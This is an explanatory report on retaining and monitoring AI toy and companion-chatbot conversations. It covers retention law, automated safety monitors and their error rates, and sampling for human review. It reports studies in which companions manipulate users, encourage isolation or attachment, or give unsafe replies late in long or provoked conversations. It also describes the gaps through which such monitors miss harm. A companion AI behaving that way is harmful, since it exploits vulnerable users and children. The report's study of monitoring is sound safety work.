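- Operators need a written retention policy, and they may not keep children's information indefinitely.

Under eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, in the text in force in June 2026, an operator may keep a child's information, including in logs, only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purpose for which it was collected. The operator must publish a written retention policy in its online privacy notice, giving the purposes for collecting the information, the business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, devoted a statement to this amendment (Bedoya, 2025). The duty to delete applies even if no parent asks, as the FTC explained in a 2018 post summarised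 by the law firm Hunton.

COPPA doesn't forbid keeping transcripts to look for harmful replies, but the operator must name that purpose in its policy, say how long it needs the transcripts, and then delete them. The rule doesn't set a maximum number of days, so operators can interpret it generously. For example, Miko's privacy policy allows the company to store biometric data for up to three years after the customer last used the product, and Senator Blackburn's office asked why. Because each use restarts the three-year period, Miko could hold data for seven years if a child plays with the robot for four.

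#### The Amazon case

The FTC's 2023 settlement with Amazon over Alexa is a warning that some reasons for keeping recordings are not good enough. According to the government's complaint, Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion, and even then failed to remove the transcripts from all of its databases. Amazon said it kept recordings to respond to commands, let parents review them and improve Alexa's speech recognition. It denied breaking the law, but the settlement order required it to delete inactive child accounts.

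Letting parents review conversations is a form of oversight and a good reason to keep the conversations for a while. The FTC objected to keeping them forever. Deletion can fail because one conversation leaves copies in several places, as the transcripts show. An operator should test deletion by holding a conversation as a fictional child, requesting its deletion, and then checking every database, backup and outside company for remaining copies.

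In September 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Apitor, which sells programmable robot toys, over an app that let a Chinese company's software collect children's locations without parental consent.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people of all ages, and it applies to foreign companies that offer products to people in the European Union. Three of its principles apply directly to logs. Purpose limitation requires a company to decide why it is collecting data and bars it from later using the data for an incompatible purpose. Data minimisation limits the data to what that purpose requires. Storage limitation bars the company from keeping data in identifiable form longer than necessary.

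A company also needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" like making the product safe. It must weigh a legitimate interest against the user's interests, with particular care if the user is a child. If an online service relies on a child's own consent, the child must be at least 16, though countries can lower this to 13. Below that age, a parent must agree. Companion apps hold many conversations about health or sex, which get even stricter protection.

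Purpose limitation has the most practical effect for an operator. If it keeps transcripts to find harmful replies, it can't simply reuse them for marketing. Conversations still reach advertisers, however. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined nine prominent chatbot services and found that several passed conversation titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies, often with an identifier that could tie them to a user. Some services also put conversations at public web addresses, where trackers could read them in full. An operator with a carefully designed log could still leak the conversations through an advertising tool in its app.

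In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million under the GDPR. It found that Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for processing personal data and had no adequate age checks, although Luka said it excluded minors.

### Whether to keep conversations at all

Many privacy advocates hold that it is safest to keep no record at all. A company can't leak, sell or misuse a conversation it never stored, and experience suggests that small companies are bad at guarding what they keep. Thacker, after five or six years of hunting for security flaws, concludes that nearly everything has them. Even if a company's security has no flaws, its administrators can read what a child said in bed. Jones raises a separate objection, arguing that Character.AI may have had no legal right to collect some of the data it is selling, and that the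 court should determine whether it did before any sale.

Safety advocates answer that nobody can find or prove a harm that left no record. Two families have sued Character.AI over the suicides of Sewell Setzer III, 14, and Juliana Peralta, 13 (Bradbury, 2026, *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*). Both lawsuits allege that conversations with the company's chatbots contributed to the death, which would be very hard to argue without a record of them. Some laws also require companion apps to detect signs of self-harm.

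Senator Hassan wrote to Bondu to ask how long the company kept transcripts and why, and how many employees could see them. In the same letter, Hassan also asked whether Bondu monitored its logs for signs of violence against children, and whether it checked conversations before a parent deleted them, in case they were evidence of a crime.

Both sides describe a real risk. The longer conversations are stored, the more a thief can take, but most of the value for safety probably comes in the first weeks, when parents complain and staff investigate. This favours keeping conversations for only a short time. The table applies several policies to the hypothetical product with 200,000 conversations a day, assuming that its monitor flags 1% of them.

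| Policy | Conversations the operator holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing | 0 | nobody can reconstruct an incident |
| Keep all for 24 hours | 200,000 | most complaints come too late |
| Keep only flagged ones, for 180 days | 360,000 | the operator loses whatever the monitor missed |
| Keep all for 30 days | 6 million | slow investigations run out of time |
| Keep all for 30 days and flagged ones for 180 | 6.3 million | harms that surface late and raised no flag |
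| Keep all for ever (after three years) | 219 million | a leak exposes everything; unlawful for children's data in the US |

Keeping only flagged conversations greatly reduces the data an operator stores, but it prevents the operator from finding out how many harmful conversations its monitor misses. If the monitor catches only half of them, the operator deletes the other half immediately. To estimate the miss rate, it would also need to keep a small random sample of unflagged conversations. Even then, a parent who complained about an unflagged reply would usually find that the record had been deleted.

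The combination of 30 and 180 days seems the best default for an operator with competent security staff. The operator then holds about 3% of what would accumulate over three years without deletion. A tiny company that can't protect six million transcripts would do better to keep a day's worth and spend the money on outside testing, though it should admit that it then can't investigate most complaints.

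Separate access controls help under any of these policies, and they are cheap. Staff need company accounts with a second login step, and reviewers can work without seeing names. Support workers can open a family's conversations only when that family asks for help, and the software records each time they do. An intruder with full control of the servers could still take just as much, so these controls can't replace deletion.

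Operators can also leave the transcripts with parents. A parent who holds a copy can prove what the toy said, and an operator that keeps no copy has no transcripts to leak. But unless parents send their copies back, the operator can't compile statistics, compare model versions or notice that 40 families have had the same bad reply. A button for sending the operator a single conversation would partly solve this. The arrangement is least suitable when the danger is at home, because if a child tells the toy about being hit by a parent, that parent holds the only record.

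## Automated monitors and their errors

An operator with a lawful log still has to find the harmful conversations in it, and only software can check every conversation. This software, called an automated monitor, misses some harmful conversations, which lowers its recall, and wrongly flags some harmless ones. The share of harmless conversations it flags is its false-positive rate.

### How the main kinds work

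The simplest monitor flags any message that contains a word or phrase from a forbidden list. It is fast and almost free, and anyone can see why it flagged a message, but it ignores context. If the list includes "matches", the monitor flags a child's message about football matches but misses a toy's explanation of how to rub two sticks together until they smoke. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) calls such pattern-matching brittle and tests language models as an alternative on posts from the social network Bluesky. Models working from written instructions scored 0.60 on random posts, nearly three times the score of Bluesky's existing system, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

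To train a classifier, people label thousands of messages as harmful or harmless, and the program learns which patterns of words go with each label. It then scores every new message and flags those that score above a threshold the operator chooses. OpenAI's moderation model and Meta's Llama Guard are well-known classifiers of this kind. A classifier can recognise a harmful sentence that nobody put on a list, but it does badly on kinds of harm missing from its training examples.

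An automated monitor applies its developer's definition of harm. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compares three classifiers on 258 therapy conversations. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2%, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", which covers medical, legal and financial advice and so includes much of what a therapist normally says.

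An operator can also have a second language model judge the exchange by giving it the conversation and a set of written rules. *GrandGuard* (2026), which deals with chatbots for elderly people, treats this as the latest step in a development that began with fixed rules. A judge handles context better, and the operator can rewrite its rules in an afternoon without collecting new examples. But it is also slower and more expensive, and its answers to the same question can vary. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked a judge the same question three times for each label they needed, and the three answers differed in 13% of cases.

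The same researchers, who work at Microsoft, combined a cheap classifier that picks out suspicious replies with a judge that checks only those. They searched for eight behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or promising always to agree with the user. On human-labelled replies, the combination reached an average precision of 86% and a recall of 76%, with 73% fewer calls to the judge. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifier cut calls by 97%. The labelled replies came from invented conversations designed to provoke the eight behaviours, so the accuracy figures may not hold for ordinary chat.

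Some monitors try to detect what the user intends or feels, such as a plan for self-harm or growing despair. In principle, they could warn of trouble before the product says anything harmful, but people in very different states of mind can type the same words. In *Beyond Her*, a study of role-play companions, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked participants about their moods because they considered software that reads emotion from text too limited to track them. The reported moods were only weakly related to whether the conversations contained risky material. Detecting intent also helps little with AI toys, since a four-year-old who asks about fire means no harm.

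Any monitor flags only what its categories cover. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) reviewed 17 published schemes for classifying harm, including those behind the OpenAI, Google and Meta classifiers. Of the 144 categories they could sort by subject, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's situation or the effect on the user. None covers a child who reveals that another person is hurting them. If a girl mentions during homework that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend got angry, these monitors have no label for it. An operator could add one, but children often complain about their parents, and Egal and Taskin expect a sensitive detector to flag thousands of remarks like "my dad yelled at me".

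### Checking inputs, outputs or whole conversations

A check on the input runs before the model answers, so it can block a dangerous request at little cost. It can also detect signs that a user is in distress, but it leaves the same gap that Chai had with its outside host.

Akpinar and colleagues argue for monitoring outputs because the operator controls that part of the conversation and because doing so reduces the need for people to label sensitive messages from users. But a reply can be impossible to judge alone. "That sounds like a great plan" is fine after a message about a picnic and dangerous after a message about not eating for a week. An output check should therefore include at least the message before the reply. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) does this for 1,586 exchanges from Character.AI and breaks down the harmful replies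 by the kind of message that came before them.

Checking the whole conversation can reveal patterns across replies, but it takes more computing. For example, the conversation about candles in the log entry above has 44 replies. A monitor that checks each reply separately would process 44 replies, while one that rechecks the whole conversation after every reply would process 1 + 2 + … + 44 = 990. The operator can save money by checking the whole conversation only every ten replies, or once at the end, but this delays the alarm.

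Monitors can also examine the model's internal computations, as Bengio and colleagues mention. This option is mostly limited to companies that run the model themselves, so a toy maker that rents a model over the internet has to monitor the text instead.

#### The time limit in live speech

Any check that runs before a toy speaks adds to the pause already caused by speech recognition, the model and speech synthesis. A companion app can hide a second's delay by showing that the character is typing, but a child may think a toy is broken if it goes silent for a few seconds. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, warn that people may disable or reject a safety system that noticeably slows the conversation.

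The operator can reduce the delay by checking one sentence at a time. At 150 words a minute, the toy takes six seconds to say a 15-word sentence, which is long enough to check the next one, so only the first sentence is delayed. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) mentions that Qwen3Guard, a free monitor, has a version for text that arrives bit by bit. But the monitor has to check each sentence without the sentences that follow. If the fourth sentence is the harmful one, the toy can stop before saying it, but the child has already heard the first three.

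For most voice products, the best arrangement is probably a fast classifier that checks each sentence before it is spoken and a slower judge that reviews the conversation a few minutes later. The judge can't prevent a harmful reply, but it can alert someone the same day.

### The SHIELD supervisory system

SHIELD is a judge for companion apps. Ben-Zion and colleagues made it by giving an ordinary language model a set of instructions, with no further training. The model receives the user's message and the companion's reply. It then returns either a code for "no intervention" or a warning. The instructions cover five problems in how a companion treats its user:

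- encouraging excessive attachment
- violating consent or personal boundaries
- taking part in role-play of abuse or crime
- manipulating the user into staying longer
- encouraging the user to withdraw from other people

To test SHIELD, the researchers used language models to generate 100 messages. These included 18 for each problem, some harmless and some meant to provoke a bad answer, and ten ordinary technical questions. They sent the messages to five chat models and obtained 498 usable conversations of one message and one reply. One author, who has worked as a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the conversations (12.9%) inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of these (a recall of 59%) and 22 of 433 appropriate conversations (a false-positive rate of 5%). Its precision was 63%.

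Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD reduced inappropriate content by 50% to 79%, depending on the chat model. That calculation counts every conversation with a warning as repaired, though a user may ignore the warning. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 47% to 71%. More importantly, excessive attachment grows over weeks, but each test conversation was only a single exchange.

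Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the 64 inappropriate conversations when the researchers used it in place of SHIELD. An operator that has installed a respected safety filter may therefore have no protection against manipulation or isolation.

### Tests on role-play and young people's conversations

Deng and colleagues studied longer conversations with real people. They built an imitation of Character.AI with 500 popular characters and recruited 102 adults in Australia who already used such apps. The participants chatted for about ten minutes a day for a week and produced 17,305 pairs of messages. OpenAI's moderation model screened every pair for harassment, hate, self-harm, sex and violence, and two of the researchers checked the pairs it flagged.

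In total, 2,912 pairs, or 17%, were counted as risky, and nearly all of these involved violence or harassment. At least some were plainly fiction, such as one in which a participant describes cutting up an enemy while an anime villain cheers. Participants with few signs of depression, loneliness or anxiety had the highest share of risky pairs, at 24%, compared with 6% to 11% in the three more vulnerable groups. An operator that ranked users by number of flags would mostly find people enjoying a violent story. The 70 pairs about self-harm probably deserve more attention than the 1,658 about violence.

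These conversations resemble real use more than invented ones do, but the researchers paid the participants, and excluded children and anyone in psychiatric treatment.

*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well automated monitors detect harmful exchanges between younger users and chatbots. Fifteen people aged 13 to 21 shared chats with services such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, and language models generated many more. The test set had 2,921 short exchanges, of which 27% were real and the rest generated. Across both kinds, 63% were harmful. OpenAI's moderation model flagged only 4.6% of the harmful exchanges, Llama Guard 3 flagged 8%, and WildGuard, another free monitor, flagged 35%. The researchers' own monitor, also called YouthSafe, flagged 89%, but they had trained it on similar data.

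The low figures partly reflect a broad definition of harm. The researchers included relationship advice from an AI and reliance on it for emotional support, which a tool for detecting threats and pornography is not designed to catch. YouthSafe also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of material used in the test. No participant was under 13, so the results may not apply to a toy for four-year-olds.

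*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 language models as judges of 2,123 real excerpts from conversations with the companion app Replika, which users had posted on Reddit. False-positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%, and no model reached 80% precision on manipulation. People tend to post their strangest conversations, and the researchers kept only excerpts that at least four of six models had already flagged as unsafe. Most of those six models had therefore wrongly flagged each of the 465 harmless excerpts, so ordinary conversations should cause fewer false alarms. But because false-positive rates varied so widely on the same excerpts, an operator has to test its judge before relying on it.

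### Harm that builds up over many turns

A monitor may miss harm in a long conversation, either because the harmful reply comes late or because the harm lies in a pattern of replies, none of which is bad enough to flag on its own.

There is good evidence that harmful replies come late in a conversation. In *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users who pushed ten companion models towards harmful behaviour in 1,300 scenarios. The share of conversations with an unsafe reply rose from 9.8% after one exchange to 28.1% after seven. Of the seven-exchange conversations with an unsafe reply, 84% had a safe first reply. Outside testers have also seen the filters of some AI toys weaken during long sessions.

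A longer conversation has more chances to go wrong, so the increase doesn't prove that each reply becomes riskier. If every reply had carried an independent 9.8% risk, 51% of the seven-exchange conversations would have failed. A monitor that checked every reply could have caught these failures, since the researchers could identify the reply where each one began. But existing monitors would have missed many of them. Even when given a description of the harms, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored zero on control, manipulation, infidelity and disregard for the user.

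The evidence that harm comes from patterns across messages is weaker. Akpinar and colleagues argue that an affectionate message may be harmless once but harmful when repeated. For example, if a companion says "I missed you" every night and adds that the user's friends don't understand them, the user may start to withdraw. In DelusionEval, a collection of longer conversations, risky behaviours appeared together, and in neighbouring replies, far more often than chance would predict. Counting them over a conversation is therefore informative, but it doesn't establish that anyone was harmed, which the researchers didn't try to measure.

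Deng and colleagues also argue for following conversations over time, because flags in their study tended to appear after some build-up. On average, the first flag of the day came 13% to 46% of the way through a participant's chat, and the last came 51% to 93% of the way through. But randomly placed flags would give similar figures. With two random flags, the first would come on average a third of the way through and the last two thirds of the way through. With six, they would come 14% and 86% of the way through.

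Some evidence also supports checking single exchanges. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) compares mental health conversations scored as a whole with the same kind of conversations scored one reply at a time, where the judge saw only the reply and the message before it. The average of the separate scores closely tracked the overall score. This suggests a compromise that takes little computation, in which the operator scores each exchange once and keeps a running average for the conversation, and perhaps for the user. A filter that discards each message's score can't keep such an average.

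Monitors that process the full transcript can look better than they are. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports that three of them separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly on invented test data. On the real Replika excerpts, even the most accurate judge got about one in seven wrong. The results also don't show how early in a conversation the three monitors could have raised the alarm.

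### Why most flags are false alarms

In the hypothetical product, four of the 200,000 daily conversations are seriously harmful. Suppose that its monitor has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which would be good by the standards of the tests above. On an average day:

- 4 harmful conversations × 70% = 2.8 correct flags
- 199,996 harmless conversations × 0.5% = about 1,000 false flags
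- 2.8 ÷ 1,002.8 = a precision of about 0.3%

Only about one flag in 360 is correct. The monitor wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless conversations, but there are 50,000 of them for every harmful one, so false flags far outnumber correct ones. The share of flags that are correct therefore depends on how common the harm is, as well as on the monitor. If the operator also looked for milder harms that occurred in 1% of conversations, and the error rates stayed the same, 59% of the flags would be correct.

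A monitor with a precision of 0.3% can still be useful, because harmful conversations are about 140 times as common among those it flags as in the whole log. Reading 1,000 flagged transcripts at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which requires eight or nine reviewers a day, compared with 1,670 to read the whole log. But nobody should act on such a flag without reading the conversation. An automatic message to parents would needlessly frighten about 360 families for each one with a real reason to worry.

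This problem does not appear in published precision figures because researchers fill their test sets with harmful examples. The table applies the error rates of five monitors to the hypothetical product. The false-positive rates for all monitors except SHIELD follow from figures Yu and colleagues published.

| Monitor | Precision in its test | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged a day (of 4) | Harmless conversations flagged a day |
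|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation model | 91% | 5% | 0.75% | 0.2 | 1,500 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 93% | 8% | 1.1% | 0.3 | 2,200 |
| WildGuard | 91% | 35% | 6% | 1.4 | 12,000 |
| YouthSafe | 88% | 89% | 21% | 3.5 | 42,000 |
| SHIELD | 63% | 59% | 5% | 2.4 | 10,000 |

YouthSafe has by far the best recall, but even with a precision of 88%, it would flag a fifth of all harmless conversations. The real numbers would differ, because these monitors are built to detect different harms and ordinary conversation, such as talk about dinosaurs, is easier to classify than test material.

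Monitors could make more errors in use than in tests, because the tests mostly used single exchanges. Suppose a monitor checks each reply separately and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent, a harmless conversation with 44 replies has about a 20% chance of being flagged at least once. A reported false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to replies or conversations.

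### Moving the threshold

An operator who changes the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. The table shows an invented but typical pattern for the hypothetical product. The second row is the monitor from the calculation above.

| Flag at a score of | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful conversations missed a year | Harmless conversations flagged a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
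| 0.95 | 40% | 0.05% | 876 | 100 | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 0.5% | 438 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 1% | 292 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 5% | 146 | 10,000 | 0.04% |

At a threshold of 0.95, one person could read all the day's flags in five hours, but the toy's explanation of how to strike a match, which scored 0.91 in the log entry above, would not be flagged. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 catches 292 more harmful conversations a year, with about 11,000 extra false alarms for each one.

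A judge that only answers yes or no has no numerical threshold, but changing the wording of its instructions has a similar effect. Ben-Zion and colleagues tried a version of SHIELD's instructions that named the five problems without explaining them. The false-positive rate fell from 5% to 2.5%, and recall fell from 59% to 30%.

The right threshold depends on what happens when the monitor flags a conversation. If the toy changes the subject, a false alarm does little harm and the threshold can be low. It should be higher if a person has to read the conversation, and higher still if the operator might suspend an account. An operator can use several thresholds on the same score.

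Adding a second monitor helps more than moving the threshold of the first. If a judge examines the 1,000 daily flags, keeping 90% of the harmful conversations and dismissing 90% of the harmless ones, about 100 false alarms and 2.5 harmful conversations remain, and precision rises from 0.3% to 2.5%. In practice the gain may be smaller, because the judge may well misjudge the same conversations as the classifier.

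### Why flags alone don't reveal recall

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations can measure precision but not recall. Suppose they find an average of 2.8 harmful conversations among about 1,000 flags a day. They would get the same result if there were four harmful conversations a day and the monitor flagged 70% of them, or if there were 28 and it flagged 10%.

Published research has the same gap. Akpinar and colleagues checked only the replies their detectors flagged in real conversations, and they acknowledge that they could not estimate recall or prevalence from these. Deng and colleagues also checked only flagged pairs, so their figure of 17% leaves out whatever OpenAI's model missed. In a test by Yu and colleagues, OpenAI's model missed 95% of the harmful exchanges, though under a much broader definition of harm.

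A change in the number of flags is just as hard to interpret. If flags fall by half after the model provider releases an update, the product may have become safer, or its harmful replies may have changed in a way the monitor doesn't detect. Somebody has to read a random sample of the conversations the monitor didn't flag to find out which.

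## Choosing conversations for human review

In sampled review, people read some of the conversations in a log. They can pick conversations at random, read those the monitor flagged, or focus on groups that seem risky, such as very long sessions. Operators learn different things from each method, so they have to decide what they most want to know.

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical product can pay reviewers to read 500 transcripts a day. At three minutes each, this takes 25 hours a day, requires four to five reviewers on duty, and costs about $243,000 a year.

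### Random samples

In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. The sample therefore resembles the whole log, including any harms that nobody thought to look for. The share of harmful conversations in the sample is an unbiased estimate of their share in the log.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare harms. If harmful conversations have prevalence p, a random sample of n conversations includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the hypothetical product, where reviewers read 500 conversations a day and 1 in 50,000 is seriously harmful, this is 1 − 0.99998⁵⁰⁰, or about 1% a day. Reviewers would see a seriously harmful conversation once every 100 days on average. The table gives the probability for other sample sizes and for more common harms.

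| Random conversations read | Harm in 1 of 100 | Harm in 1 of 1,000 | Harm in 1 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (one day) | 99% | 39% | 1% |
| 3,500 (one week) | over 99% | 97% | 7% |
| 15,000 (30 days) | over 99% | over 99% | 26% |
| 150,000 (300 days) | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

Reading a random sample of conversations works well for measuring milder harms. If these harms occur in 1% of conversations, a week's sample contains about 35 of them, enough for the operator to estimate their prevalence to within about 0.3 percentage points.

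#### When the sample contains no harm

A random sample with no harmful conversations puts an upper bound on how common harm is likely to be, though it doesn't prove that the product is harmless. By the rule of three, if n random conversations contain no harm, the operator can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below 3/n. The rule follows from the formula above, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety researchers use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect.

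To show that serious harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 50,000 conversations, the operator needs to review 3 × 50,000 = 150,000 conversations and find no serious harm in any of them. That takes 300 days and costs about $200,000. The operator has to keep the counts for that long, but not the transcripts.

Even a fairly safe product can fail this test. If exactly 1 in 50,000 conversations is harmful, a sample of 150,000 contains three harmful conversations on average, and contains none only 5% of the time. A product with a tenth of that rate would pass 74% of the time.

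The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study reports no side effects, readers check how thorough the search was, how many patients took part and for how long. If reviewers notice only 80% of harmful conversations, the operator needs 187,500 clean ones instead of 150,000. 300 days of reading also probably covers several versions of the product. If a version has been in use for 12 days, reviewers have read only 6,000 of its conversations, which supports an upper limit of 1 in 2,000 on its rate of harmful conversations.

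An operator that read 15,000 random conversations last month and found nothing serious can claim only that probably fewer than 1 in 5,000 are seriously harmful. At 200,000 conversations a day, there could still be up to 40 seriously harmful ones every day.

### Flags and high-risk groups

Reviewers find far more harm by reading flagged conversations than by reading random ones. Only about 0.3% of the hypothetical monitor's flags are correct, but 500 flagged conversations contain 1.4 seriously harmful ones on average, 140 times as many as 500 random conversations. Reviewers learn nothing from flagged conversations about the harm that the monitor misses.

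The operator can also choose by stratum, a group that it defines in advance using information already in the log. Several strata deserve extra reading:

- Long sessions, because harmful replies often come late, as Liao and colleagues found.
- Late hours, when an adult may be lonely or in distress and a child's parents are asleep.
- New software versions, because nobody knows yet how they behave. If 1% of users have a new version, a random sample of 500 contains only about five of their conversations.
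- Young users, because the same reply can do them more harm. The operator often has to guess who they are, since children may sign up as adults.

In the example given earlier, the 2,000 daily conversations that last more than an hour include two of the four seriously harmful ones. Reviewers who read 500 of these a day would find one harmful conversation every two days on average. They would also measure the rate of harm in long sessions, but an operator that read nothing else would learn nothing about the other 198,000 conversations.

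*RealCompanion* (2026), a collection of real companion conversations, uses both approaches to find messages that a companion can answer properly only if it remembers earlier conversation. Of 1,169 usable messages drawn without regard to this requirement, 40 qualified. A targeted search through 11,581 other messages added 364. The researchers used the larger set of qualifying messages for comparisons that needed many examples, but calculated how common such messages were from the original 1,169 alone.

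### Correcting for unequal sampling

An operator can review risky conversations at a higher rate and still estimate the prevalence of harmful conversations across the whole product, if it knows each conversation's chance of selection. It weights each sampled conversation by 1 divided by that chance. The estimated prevalence is the total weight of the harmful conversations in the sample divided by the total weight of the whole sample.

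Suppose that reviewers read 250 of the 2,000 long conversations and 250 of the 198,000 others. Each long conversation stands for 8 conversations, and each of the others stands for 792. The reviewers are looking for milder harms, and find them in 25 long conversations and 2 others:

- without weights: 27 ÷ 500 = 5.4%
- with weights: (25 × 8 + 2 × 792) ÷ 200,000 = 1,784 ÷ 200,000 = 0.9%

The unweighted figure is six times too high because half of the sample comes from the riskiest 1% of conversations. The weighted figure is unbiased, but one more harmful conversation among the 250 ordinary ones would raise it from 0.9% to 1.3%.

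*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that samples content every day at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, to estimate how common rule-breaking content is. The system is more likely to select items that users see often and items that a safety model scores highly. Weighting then corrects the estimate for this uneven selection. In three policy areas, using the safety score increased the share of rule-breaking items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

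In simulations, making the safety score less accurate left the estimates almost unbiased but widened their confidence intervals by up to 63%. An operator can so use a mediocre monitor to choose conversations without relying on it to define harm. But if the selection favours high scores too strongly, the few low-scoring conversations in the sample get very large weights. In the most extreme setting Dobi and colleagues simulated, the confidence interval was nearly three times as wide as in their normal setting.

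Weighting can't correct a sample if nobody knows each conversation's chance of being selected. User complaints and transcripts that a reviewer found interesting can reveal faults, but they can't show how common those faults are.

### Estimating what the monitor misses

To estimate recall, reviewers have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations as well as the flagged ones. Suppose the hypothetical monitor also catches 70% of the milder harms that occur in 1% of conversations, flagging 1,400 of these a day and missing 600. If reviewers read 500 unflagged conversations a day for 30 days, they should find about 46 of the missed ones. Scaling that count up to all unflagged conversations gives an estimated recall of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 76%, which is accurate enough to decide whether the monitor needs replacing.

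The same method barely works for serious harm. Only 1.2 of the roughly 199,000 unflagged conversations a day are seriously harmful, so reviewers would find about one in 300 days of reading. If they found none, the operator could still be missing as many as four a day, by the rule of three. With 2.8 correct flags a day, the operator could conclude only that recall was above 41%.

Researchers have had this problem with other kinds of transcript. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) tests software that scans transcripts of AI agents for violations. Human graders aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. The researchers still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the share of violations the scanner caught had wide confidence intervals.

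Dividing the unflagged conversations by score helps reviewers choose which ones to read. In the threshold table above, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 raised recall from 70% to 90%. About 9,000 conversations a day score between those values, and an average of 0.8 of them are seriously harmful. Reading 500 of these a day would turn up about 13 seriously harmful conversations in 300 days, instead of one. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests the general method in a simulation, using software that looks for passages about wages in notes of meetings with firms. Drawing equal numbers from ten score bands and weighting the results cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

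Reviewers should still read some of the conversations that the monitor scores lowest. If a child tells a toy that someone is hurting them, and the monitor has no category for this, the conversation may score close to zero.

#### Letting a language model read the sample

Pinterest has a language model label most of its sample, which cuts costs by more than 90%, and people check a random part of its work. The savings let an operator draw a much larger sample, but the model's errors distort the result. The true prevalence is (m − f) ÷ (r − f), where m is the share of the sample the model labels as harmful, r is its recall and f is its false-positive rate. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening.

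If 1% of conversations were harmful, a model with 80% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate would label 1.3% of all conversations as harmful, and the correction formula would recover the 1%. For harm that occurs in 1 in 50,000 conversations, the correction is almost useless, because an operator that mistook a false-positive rate of 0.50% for 0.49% would get an estimate seven times too high. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses the correction to count pregnancies recorded in police crash reports, includes a similar warning about a prevalence of around one in a thousand.

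A sensible split of the hypothetical product's 500 transcripts might be 200 random ones, 150 near misses, 100 long sessions and 50 from the newest version, with flags read separately. The random sample matters most to anyone judging the product from outside, because its results don't depend on the operator's guesses about where the harm is.

### How voice assistant companies have used human graders

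The makers of voice assistants have had people review samples of users' recordings on a large scale for years, though users learned of it mostly from journalists. In April 2019, Bloomberg's *Amazon confirms it is listening to "extremely small sample" of what you tell Alexa* reported that thousands of people around the world were listening to Alexa recordings, transcribing them and adding notes. Two workers in Bucharest said a reviewer went through as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift. Reports about Google Assistant and Apple's Siri followed in July. Contractors who graded Siri recordings described similar work to The Guardian or other newspapers, and one said that Apple's contractors had to hear more than 1,000 recordings a shift, according to IAPP's *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings*.

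The samples were a small share of all requests. Apple reported reviewing less than 0.2% in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), and Google reported around 0.2% of audio clips in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*. But a sample's power depends on how many conversations it contains, not on their share of the total. At 0.2%, the hypothetical product's reviewers would read 400 conversations a day and almost never find a seriously harmful one. At the same rate and prevalence, reviewers of an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would read 200,000, including four seriously harmful ones.

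#### Speech recognition or safety

Those large samples did little for safety, because most graders checked whether the assistant had understood the user. Amazon said in a statement published by GeekWire that it used the work to train its speech recognition and language understanding. Google described its reviewers as language experts who transcribed audio to improve speech technology.

Apple came closest to overseeing outputs. Its graders checked whether the user had meant to activate Siri, whether Siri had recognized the request correctly, and whether it had responded appropriately. But a contractor told The Guardian that graders could report only technical problems, and that there was "nothing about reporting the content". A grader who reviews 1,000 recordings in a nine-hour shift has about 32 seconds for each, which is enough to check a misheard word but not to judge a conversation.

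The Alexa reviewers had a similar problem. Two of them believed they had heard a sexual assault, and employees in Romania who asked for guidance on such cases were told that it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere, according to Bloomberg's report as quoted by 9to5Mac. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings.

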